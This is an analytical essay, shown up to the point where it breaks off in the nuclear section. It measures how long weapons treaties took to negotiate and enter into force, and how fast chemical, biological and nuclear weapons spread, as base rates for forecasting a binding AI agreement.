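# How long weapons treaties take, how fast weapons spread, and what both imply for AI agreements

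## The forecasting question and the dates to measure

In arms control, states agree to limit the kinds of weapons they build, the number they keep, and how they test or use them. Since 1945 governments have written treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and several other kinds of weapon. Since 2023 they have also met at summits on artificial intelligence and issued joint declarations, which are not legally binding. Diplomats are now discussing whether a binding agreement on AI could follow, and how soon.

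If states set out to write a binding rule on an AI capability, would the rule be in place before the capability had spread widely? The answer depends on how long treaties take and how fast the technology spreads, and the history of weapons provides dates for both.

Speed matters because a rule is easiest to apply while few actors have the technology. In 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for an end to all nuclear test explosions. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by the British disarmament institute ACRONYM, recounts that Britain had only just joined the United States and the Soviet Union in the nuclear arms race at that time. Agreement among those three countries would have stopped all nuclear testing. The UN General Assembly adopted a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them still have not.

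A rule that is easy to apply can still be hard to agree on. The three states that had nuclear weapons in 1954 wanted to keep testing, and in 1963 they settled for a ban that left underground tests legal. Pressure for a rule also tends to come late. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, a Secure World Foundation study based on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, concluded that an arms control treaty needs a sense of urgency to get started, from either a horrific use of the weapon or an imminent threat of disaster. A horrific use can happen only after somebody has the weapon, so states may not want a rule until years after it would have been easiest to enforce. Only the historical record can show how long that gap tends to be.

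### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in similar past cases. The past cases a forecaster chooses as comparable are the reference class.

Suppose a builder promises a household a new kitchen in six weeks. The household could judge the promise by going through the plan, from the plumbing to the tiles, or by asking neighbours who have used the same builder. Of eight such neighbours, five got their kitchens after 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20 weeks, two are still waiting in weeks 16 and 30, and one gave up. None had a kitchen within six weeks, and that is better evidence than a close study of the plan. The eight neighbours are the reference class, and their waiting times give the base rate.

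Even this small calculation is easy to get wrong. Four of the eight households had a finished kitchen by week 14, which is 50%. Counting only the five finished kitchens would raise that to 80%. Some neighbours will count from the day the builder arrived and others from the day they first called him, so their answers may differ by months. People can also disagree about which kitchens belong in the class. Including every kitchen in the country would give a much larger sample, but most of those kitchens had a different builder.

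Treaties raise the same difficulties, and there are fewer cases to study. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, uses a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to study how AI agreements might fare. Many of the 128 are unlike anything proposed for AI, since they include two-party deals and at least one purely political bargain, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Only a dozen or two are treaties that are open to all states and limit a particular weapon.

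The argument for using weapons treaties as the reference class is that states approach weapons and powerful AI with the same worry about what a rival will do with an advantage. Bennett found that states enter arms control mainly to improve their relative position, and that mutual trust helps but is not essential. The argument against is that private companies build most AI and, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, a company can move to a country with laxer rules but an army cannot. Using environmental treaties instead would give much shorter times. For example, states adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987, two years after the framework convention on which it rests. Because the choice of class can determine the forecast, it is best to fix the class before looking at the durations, and to work out the answer for a second class as a check.

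### The stages of a treaty

A treaty starts with a proposal, in which a government or an official body calls for the rule. The next step is a mandate, the decision by which states authorise some body to negotiate. The negotiation ends in adoption, which does not bind any state. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the text.

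A state usually consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, not when it signs it. A state that signs subject to ratification signals that it intends to continue the process and takes on one modest duty, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in 1999 rejected the test-ban treaty that the president had signed.

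Entry into force is the date on which the treaty becomes law for the states that have consented to it. The text normally sets the condition, most often a fixed number of ratifications, which must sometimes include those of certain states. The last stage on the list is working verification, when the inspectors, sensors and laboratories that parties use to check on each other are operating. It has a separate date because such a system takes years to build, and it can come before other stages.

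"Binding" has a precise legal meaning here. Under Article 26 in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), an online copy of the agreement that codified treaty law, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. According to the United Nations guide, an instrument must meet four conditions to count as a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties; they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties; international law must govern the instrument; and it must be in writing. Its title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to avoid obligations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty. A treaty can be binding even if no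 one enforces it or its parties are free to leave. Parties to the test-ban treaty, for example, could leave on six months' notice.

Agreements tend to stall at ratification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured the "ratification gap", the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. They put it at 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. Neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the presence of dispute procedures was statistically significantly related to the gap, and they suspect domestic politics instead. The work came out of a two-day research sprint, and its figures are somewhat behind current UN records, so the null result is suggestive at best. A larger weakness is that the gap measures how many states are absent, which matters much less than which states they are. Nine of the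 test-ban treaty's 188 signatories have not ratified it, a gap of 5%, yet that treaty is not in force, while all three treaties with wide gaps are.

### The consensus rule

Two thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference can adopt a treaty text, unless they choose another rule. The disarmament bodies instead work by consensus, which lets any one state block a decision. UNODA (2026), the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs, traces this rule to 1978, when the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament told the Committee on Disarmament to work by consensus. That committee became the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva and the main standing forum for negotiating arms treaties.

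The consensus rule makes sense because a treaty on nuclear tests does little unless the nuclear powers accept it, and those powers will not bargain over their arsenals where other states can outvote them. But the rule also lets one government stop negotiations long before there is a text to vote on. The Conference set up a subsidiary body on a test ban in 1982, but according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, disagreement over the body's mandate blocked tangible progress for years. The Conference has not produced a treaty since 1996.

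The same thing happened in November 2026, at a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular weapons. Most of those present wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that talks among 128 countries would continue until 2028.

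States can get round the rule by changing the venue. In the summer of 1996 India blocked the Conference from sending the finished test-ban text to the General Assembly. It objected to the clause on entry into force and to the fact that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date. On 22 August Australia submitted an identical text to the Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it 19 days later, on 10 September. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) puts the vote at 158 to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

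It did not remove the veto, however. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex, those with nuclear programmes of their own, have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it forever by not ratifying. India, which had objected to this clause, is one of the nine states now holding the treaty up.

### Four treaty dates and three spread dates

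Four dates describe a treaty well enough for forecasting: first proposal, start of formal talks, adoption and entry into force. Any two of them give a duration.

The first proposal is the date on which a government or an official body first formally called for the rule. Counting from this date includes the years in which nobody would negotiate, which are often most of the total. But proposals are easy to make, and many go nowhere and leave little trace, so the ones that historians remember are mostly those that led to something. Appeals by scientists and campaigners do not count, which keeps the date reasonably firm but makes it later than the start of public concern.

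Formal talks begin when a body with a mandate, or a conference that states have called for the purpose, starts work on a text. The records nearly always give the day. But states rarely grant a mandate until they have decided that they want the treaty, so counting from this date leaves out the hardest part, which is reaching that decision. The wording of a mandate can also make it unclear whether formal talks have begun. The Conference's body of 1982 could discuss a test ban but not negotiate one, so its work does not count as formal talks. It is arguable whether a decision to "elaborate" an instrument marks the start.

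Adoption is the cleanest end point because it falls on a single day, means the same thing for every treaty, and does not depend on the politics of dozens of parliaments. It is also when states that intend to comply know what they must comply with. But states are not legally bound until the treaty enters into force, and those dates are harder to compare because each treaty sets its own threshold. A treaty that needs 20 ratifications from any states can become law within a couple of years while every major producer stays outside, whereas one that needs the producers may wait for decades. A date of entry into force therefore means little without a note of which key states had joined by then. Key states are those whose participation the rule needs if it is to limit the technology.

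The dates to measure for a technology's spread are when it gained its second, fifth and tenth holders. A holder is a state or other actor with a working version at its own disposal, whether built or bought.

The second holder ends a monopoly. Before that date the first holder can limit the technology by its own restraint, and afterwards it needs an agreement. Five holders can still negotiate a deal together, though it is already harder. If each holder wants assurance about every other, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which is 1 for two holders, 10 for five and 45 for ten. By the tenth holder, private understandings among a few governments are no longer enough, and states need general rules with inspections in many countries. The cut-offs at five and ten are arbitrary, but they make it possible to compare very different technologies on one scale.

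A count of holders treats a superpower's arsenal and a single crude device alike. Some states have hidden programmes for years, so the public date may be late, which makes spread look slower than it was. Other dates do not exist, such as the date of the tenth nuclear holder, because nuclear weapons have nine holders after eight decades and there may never be a tenth.

### The test-ban treaty as a worked example

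The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, of any size, anywhere. Such a ban was first proposed in 1954. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a short legal note, describes Nehru's appeal that year, which followed a large American thermonuclear test in the Pacific, as the first international call for a comprehensive ban. A United Nations paper prepared for the parties to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also dates negotiation on the subject from 1954, when India proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. A standstill is not a permanent ban, but both sources give the same year.

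Four decades of partial measures followed. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1974 and 1976, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons. They opened talks with Britain on a full ban in 1977, but these collapsed in 1980 after changes of government in London and Washington. In January 1991, 118 states met to consider extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opposed the extension.

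Then the politics shifted quickly. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in October 1991, France in April 1992 and the United States that October. On 25 January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament gave its test-ban committee a mandate to negotiate. By ACRONYM's count, the committee had discussed the issue in one form or another for 23 years.

The negotiation took two years and seven months, and drafting difficulties explain only part of that. By September 1994 the committee had a 95-page text with over a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed words. A year later it had 97 pages and over 1,200 pairs, although the states had by then settled much of the substance. The hardest issue was how large an explosion the treaty should allow. The United States wanted to allow yields of up to 1.8 kilograms, Britain 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia up to 10 tons and France reportedly 100 to 300 tons. On 10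 August 1995 France gave up its threshold, and a day later President Clinton committed the United States to zero. Outside events also determined much of the timing. France and China did not want a treaty before 1996 because they wanted to finish tests or keep the option of testing. But the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had called in May 1995 for a test ban "no later than 1996", and an American law required a plan for achieving one by 30 September 1996.

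The test ban treaty has not entered into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported 179 ratifications after Tonga's in the summer of 2026, with nine of the 44 required states missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which reduced the number of required states that had ratified from 36 to 35. The table shows how the choice of dates changes the answer.

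| Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, 1954 | Adoption, September 1996 | 42 years |
| Three-way talks, 1977 | Adoption, September 1996 | 19 years |
| Conference's subsidiary body, 1982 | Adoption, September 1996 | 14 years |
| Formal talks, January 1994 | Adoption, September 1996 | 2 years 7 months |
| Formal talks, January 1994 | Entry into force | almost 33 years so far, as of December 2026 |
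| First proposal, 1954 | Entry into force | 72 years so far |

The test ban treaty took 42 years, took less than three, or has yet to enter into force, depending on which dates we measure. The total time is T = W + N + R, where W is the wait from first proposal to formal talks, N is the negotiation up to adoption, and R is the time from adoption to entry into force. For the test ban, W is about 40 years, N is 2.6, and R is 30 and still growing. Most arguments about whether treaties are slow or fast are about which of the three terms to include.

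"Never arrived" is also a slightly misleading description of the treaty. Its monitoring network is 90% complete, according to Peace and Health Blog, and detected every North Korean test between 2006 and 2017, so a good part of the verification has worked for two decades without the treaty in force. The head of the test-ban organisation told the General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. It is hard to say how much of this decline the treaty caused, since four of the five main nuclear powers had already stopped testing, at least for a time, before it was adopted. The restraint is also fragile, as both the United States and Russia threatened to resume tests in late 2025.

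### Two common errors

The most common mistake is to count only from the start of formal talks, because that date is easy to find and makes the times look encouragingly short. Two years and seven months would be a fair guide to a new treaty if states had already agreed a mandate, faced a deadline and spent decades on the technical groundwork. For a rule that no government has yet agreed to negotiate, that figure leaves out W entirely. Bennett found that in most cases work on definitions and verification had gone on for years, sometimes decades, before official negotiations opened. Counting only from the first proposal is a less common mistake, and it overstates the time needed because it includes long periods when the great powers were not trying to reach an agreement.

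The other mistake is to count only the treaties that succeeded. Bennett's study picked its ten treaties partly for their ratifications, their rates of compliance and the harm they had reduced. That selection suits a study of what successful treaties have in common, but it excludes the failures needed to estimate how long an attempt takes. A list of treaties by date of entry into force omits the test ban, which has not entered into force, so the average time for the remaining treaties is shorter. Such a list also leaves out the talks that broke down in 1980 and the conference of 1991. Of these three attempts at a complete ban, only one produced a text, and it is not yet law. The accurate entry for the test ban is "more than 72 years", and statisticians have methods for averaging open-ended figures like this with finished ones.

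## The record for chemical and biological weapons

In 1968 the disarmament committee in Geneva, a forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament, took up chemical and biological weapons as one subject. It finished a treaty banning biological weapons by the end of 1971, but the treaty banning chemical weapons took another 21 years. Because the same governments began work on both in the same forum and year, the two treaties are close to a controlled comparison. The biggest difference between the texts is that the chemical treaty provides for inspectors and the biological one does not.

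Chemical weapons also have a legal history going back to 1899. Including it makes the chemical case eight times as long.

### Bans on use, 1899 and 1925

Russia, still an agrarian society, called a peace conference at The Hague in 1899 because it feared what industry would do to armaments, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. The conference failed to limit armaments, but on 29 July the delegates signed a declaration, reproduced in ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in which the parties promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side. The declaration entered into force on 4 September 1900 for a first group that included Germany, France and Russia, according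 to the depositary's record, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. Britain joined in August 1907, and the United States is not listed as a party.

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The declaration banned gas shells, so using cylinders did not break its wording. Britain released chlorine from its own cylinders at Loos on 25 September, five months later. It could respond quickly because there was little to invent. UNODA describes the gases of that war as well-known commercial chemicals in standard munitions. Both sides soon began using gas shells, despite the ban. The declaration no longer bound the belligerents from 1917, when the United States entered the war. Gas killed roughly 100,000 people in the war.

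The next rule came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, held in Geneva from 4 May to 17 June 1925, where delegates also wrote the one-page Geneva Protocol banning chemical warfare. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in a note on the biological convention for the UN's legal library, writes that the original proposal covered only gases and that Poland had it extended to biological warfare. The protocol entered into force on 8 February 1928. As Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it belongs to the laws of war, so it left states free to make and stockpile the weapons. Many states also reserved the right to reply in kind, which reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first.

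Some key states were slow to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The United States signed it in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975. Japan had also signed without ratifying when it used gas in China. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia even though it had ratified the protocol. The armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, but historians still dispute whether this was because they feared retaliation, thought enemy troops were too well protected, or had moral objections.

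Both rules took only weeks to negotiate because neither required a state to give up a weapon or open a factory to foreigners.

### What held up the chemical ban, and what released it

A ban on possession was harder to reach. The League's disarmament conference of 1932 might have produced one, but it stalled within two years, and the League discontinued it in 1937. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for disarmament that included eliminating all chemical and bacteriological stockpiles. This was one clause in a plan to abolish nearly all weapons, which was never carried out. American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam revived the subject at the UN, and in 1968 Sweden got it onto the agenda in Geneva.

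The chemical talks made slow progress after the biological treaty split off. *The projected chemical weapons convention*, a 1990 guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists several draft treaties from the 1970s and talks between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1980. The US-Soviet talks produced most of the later treaty's mechanisms, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history published by India's national authority for the chemical convention (NACWC). The mechanisms included controls on precursors (the ingredients of chemical agents), a permanent secretariat, routine inspections of declared sites, and "challenge" inspections, which a party can demand at a site it suspects.

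On 17 March 1980 the Geneva committee began work on a chemical weapons convention and set up a working group. The group's mandate allowed it to define the issues for a future negotiation but not to draft a treaty.

Verification was the main obstacle, because the compliance system had to be effective without being too intrusive (United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, 2011). Ordinary chemical plants make pesticides and plastics from some of the same ingredients as nerve gas, so effective inspections have to include private factories, where companies worry about trade secrets. Governments also worried about secrets at their military sites.

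Cold War distrust made this worse. In November 1983 the United States invited members of the Conference to its chemical weapons depot at Tooele, Utah, to see how inspectors could verify destruction. Fifty diplomats from 30 countries came, but the Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania declined, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a full American draft treaty in Geneva, with mandatory challenge inspections. Moscow dismissed it at once, but it became the basis of what negotiators called the rolling text, a single draft carried from session to session that recorded both agreed passages and disagreements.

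During the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale, and relations between the superpowers improved. In 1984 the UN Secretary-General announced that Iraq had used the weapons against Iran. The Conference then gave the working group a mandate to draft a ban. In August 1987 the Soviet Union said that it would accept intrusive inspections and even extend them. In March 1988 Iraq gassed Kurdish civilians in the north of the country, and newspapers around the world printed the photographs. In September 1989 Bush, by then president, told the General Assembly that the United States no longer insisted on total verifiability and would settle for "a level of verification that gives us confidence to go forward." In 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. That agreement never entered into force, but it showed other states that both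 were willing to give the weapons up.

Iraq's gas attacks probably led to the drafting mandate, but the order of events suggests that they did not produce the treaty itself. Iraq went on using gas for four years while the main dispute, over inspections, remained unresolved. Negotiators made progress on inspections only when Soviet policy changed. The Halabja photographs of 1988 added pressure when a deal had already become possible, so it is hard to say what they would have achieved in, say, 1982.

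Negotiators still had to win over industry and the developing countries. Chemical companies joined the discussions in 1986, and from late 1988 governments ran trial inspections at industrial and military sites. Several Arab states wanted to link the treaty to nuclear disarmament. Many developing countries cared mostly about buying chemicals freely, and the industrial countries compromised by promising to review their export controls, including those they coordinated through the Australia Group. According to NACWC, this promise was probably the key to broad support. The United States also gave up its demand to keep a reserve stock of chemical weapons and the right to retaliate with them.

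Bush then got agreement on a one-year deadline. In June 1992 the chairman of the chemical weapons committee told the Conference on Disarmament that success had seemed reachable since the mid-1980s, but "a real sense of urgency" had developed only in the previous year. The chairman wrote his own compromises into the disputed passages, and the Conference adopted the text on 3 September 1992. Bennett puts the convention under the heading "flawless timing".

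Some 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the first two days after it opened for signature on 13 January 1993. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, regardless of which states had ratified. Hungary supplied the 65th in late 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 parties. The United States had ratified four days earlier, and Russia followed in November. If the convention had required ratification by named states, as the test ban treaty does, Russia alone could have delayed it. Before the convention took effect, a preparatory commission in The Hague spent four years recruiting and training inspectors, equipping a laboratory and writing procedures, so that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could start work immediately.

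### The biological ban and its missing inspectors

In August 1968 Britain submitted a paper in Geneva proposing that states deal with biological weapons first, separately from chemical weapons, and in July 1969 it tabled a draft treaty. That November President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. These weapons were easy to give up because military planners had never relied much on them. They act slowly and can drift back over the troops that release them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth compared historical attempts to restrain weapons and concluded that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to limit it.

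The Soviet Union and its allies opposed separating biological from chemical weapons in the negotiations until March 1971. On 5 August the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts. The committee finished its work on 28 September, and the General Assembly approved the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The Biological Weapons Convention needed ratification by 22 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and entered into force on 26 March 1975. All three had either written the text or asked for it, unlike several of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban before it can take effect.

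Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because they left out inspectors, a secretariat and any duty to declare stocks. The convention has 15 articles and, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, is barely half as long as a single article of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations, and if those fail it can complain to the Security Council, where each of the three governments that sponsored the treaty has a veto. Verification was already familiar from the NPT, which the same committee had finished three years earlier and which relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the superpowers preferred to do without it for biological weapons.

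The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme and expanded it after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. FAS notes that the cause remained controversial for decades and that the outbreak raised doubts about Soviet compliance just as talks on chemical weapons were starting. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. South Africa, also a party to the convention, ran a smaller programme in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, filled bombs and warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

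Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much the same fermenters, and a small stock of a pathogen can grow into a large one within days. The parties evidently thought inspections were still worth having, since they later tried to add them. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible measures, and in 1995 a new body began six and a half years of negotiations on a binding verification protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The talks ended without an agreed text, and the subject stayed off the agenda for two decades.

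Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In August 2026, after the group's ninth session, its secretariat calculated that 93.5% of the draft report was marked as agreed or nearly agreed. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports this figure and a warning from Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal in December. The last session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and has five working days. Even full success would be modest, since the group expects to create two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, while its text on verification mostly lists possible topics for further discussion. Some delegates have started to talk about moving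 the work to another forum.

Leaving out verification allowed states to ban biological weapons about two decades before chemical weapons. But 51 years after it entered into force, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. States feel less pressure to negotiate verification once they have a treaty, and the governments that blocked it in 1971 could block it again in 2001.

### How many states had these weapons

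Germany was the first state to use chemical weapons on a large scale, in April 1915, and Britain became the second state to have them within five months. France, Austria-Hungary and Russia followed during 1916, so the fifth state had them about a year and a half after the first. Italy and the United States had gas by the end of the war. The tenth state probably acquired chemical weapons in the 1930s, but no official list exists, and the date depends on whether a stockpile of a few tonnes of mustard gas counts. UNODA estimates that about 25 states were developing chemical weapons capabilities in the 1970s and 1980s.

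Eight states have declared stocks under the convention: the United States, Russia, India, Albania, Libya, Iraq, Syria and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, which is widely understood to be South Korea. Together they declared 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared stocks had then been destroyed. This took 26 years, although the convention originally allowed ten.

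The figures of 25 and eight can both be right, because "developing capabilities" is a looser test than owning a stock. Some states also probably got rid of their weapons quietly before they joined. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, so they have declared nothing, and some parties lied about their weapons.

Syria is the best-documented case of a country lying about its chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve-gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and OPCW (2026) still could not call it accurate and complete in May 2026. That month, with the help of the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's, inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN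 Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September a team had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Rudaw. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) that he did not believe a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible. Libya's hidden stock also came to light only after its government fell, in 2011. A count of declared stocks is therefore a minimum. Still, inspectors had publicly doubted Syria's declaration for 12 years, whereas governments spent the first 12 years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak arguing over whether tainted meat had caused it.

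The count is much less reliable for biological weapons, because parties have no legal duty to declare stocks. Since 1986 they have exchanged information on laboratories and, later, on past programmes, but the commitment is only political and many states ignore it. Germany used anthrax and glanders to sabotage livestock in the First World War. France and the Soviet Union had programmes in the 1920s and Japan in the 1930s, and Britain began one in 1940, followed by the United States. The second programme therefore dates from the 1920s and the fifth from around 1940, while the tenth could fall anywhere from the 1940s to the 1980s. These dates, which may be off by a decade, mark the start of programmes. Usable weapons in most cases came some years later, if at all.

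### Is the chemical ban a 98-year case or a 12-year one?

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 98 years after the Hague declaration. UNODA's history of the convention counts only 12 years of negotiations, from 1980 to 1992. Other official and semi-official accounts give different dates. The chairman's note of 1992 dates discussion of a complete ban to 1961 and the formal negotiating mandate to 1983. A Red Cross note reproduced on lagen.nu dates the negotiations from 1972 to 1992. In a report on vLex, Rolf Ekéus, the committee's chairman in 1984, said that his committee had negotiated the text of a convention for the first time that year.

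The 1899 declaration, the 1925 protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention should be counted as three cases, not as a single 98-year process ending with the convention's entry into force. The first two were complete agreements, which states negotiated in weeks and brought into force within three years. They regulated the use of gas, while the convention regulates possession. The treaties are connected, since Zanders argues that outlawing the use of gas laid the foundations for eliminating it decades later, and the convention's negotiators saw themselves as finishing the work of 1925. But the early agreements belong only in a forecast of how soon states might agree on some binding rule, however weak, and not in a forecast of how soon they might agree to give something up and let inspectors check.

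The 12-year figure is too long because it starts with the chemical working group of 1980. Like the test ban's body of 1982, that group had no mandate to negotiate, so its work does not count as formal talks. By the same rule, the formal chemical talks began in 1984 and took about eight years.

Which proposal counts as the first is also a matter of judgement. The superpowers called for an end to chemical and biological stocks in 1961, but as part of general disarmament, a plan that could fail for reasons unrelated to these weapons. It seems better to count from 1968, when each kind of weapon got its own proposal. From then, the chemical ban took 24 years to adopt, with a 16-year wait followed by an eight-year negotiation, and 29 years to enter into force. The biological ban took three years to adopt and under seven to enter into force. Counting from 1961 would add seven years to each of these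 totals.

The League of Nations conference, the two-party chemical weapons talks of 1976 to 1980 and the negotiations of 1995 to 2001 on a verification protocol for biological weapons all ended without a treaty. The last failure matters most because the negotiators were trying to add inspections to a ban that nearly every major state had already accepted. States still have not agreed on inspections, 31 years after those negotiations began.

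| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on use | 1899, 1925 | 1925 |
| First proposal of a ban on possession | 1968 (1961 within general disarmament) | 1968 (1961 within general disarmament) |
| Formal talks | 1984 (1980 without a drafting mandate) | 1969 |
| Adoption | 3 September 1992 | 16 December 1971 |
| Entry into force | 29 April 1997 | 26 March 1975 |
| Verification | Inspections since 1997 | None; protocol talks failed in 2001 |
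| Second holder | September 1915 | 1920s (programmes) |
| Fifth holder | 1916 | About 1940 (programmes) |
| Tenth holder | Probably the 1930s | Unclear, 1940s to 1980s |

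## The record for nuclear weapons

Few weapons have prompted a disarmament proposal as quickly as the atomic bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 15 November the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy, and on 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to achieve it. The United States presented its plan on 14 June, ten months after Hiroshima, when it was still the only state with the bomb. The attempt failed, which shows that an early start is not enough to get a treaty ahead of a technology.

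### The Baruch Plan

The plan grew out of a March report by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, their panel followed the lead of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in proposing an international authority that would own or run every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. This would have simplified inspection, because any such plant run by anyone else would have been illegal, and inspectors would not have had to determine its purpose.

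President Truman sent Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch added swift penalties for violations that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and consider enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The American sequence required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet sequence required the United States to disarm on trust. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. On 31 December the commission approved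 Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Any action then depended on the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the quarrels over sequence and veto. Stalin's papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he approved a Soviet call for international inspection bodies in November 1946, a few weeks after an adviser warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all control. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials were hardly more committed to international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge that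 by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They had fewer sources on the Soviet side than on the American one, but Stalin's papers are consistent with their conclusion.

The negotiators also had very little time. Baruch told the commission that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, three years and two months after his speech. Even if all sides had negotiated sincerely, they would have had to agree on a treaty, ratify it and set up the authority in that time. The later chemical weapons talks took eight years just to agree on a text. The Baruch Plan belongs in a base rate as a failed attempt.

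### The partial test ban

The next long negotiation was over testing. India called for a halt in 1954, and in May 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to tests in its proposals to a UN disarmament subcommittee. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003), and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout.

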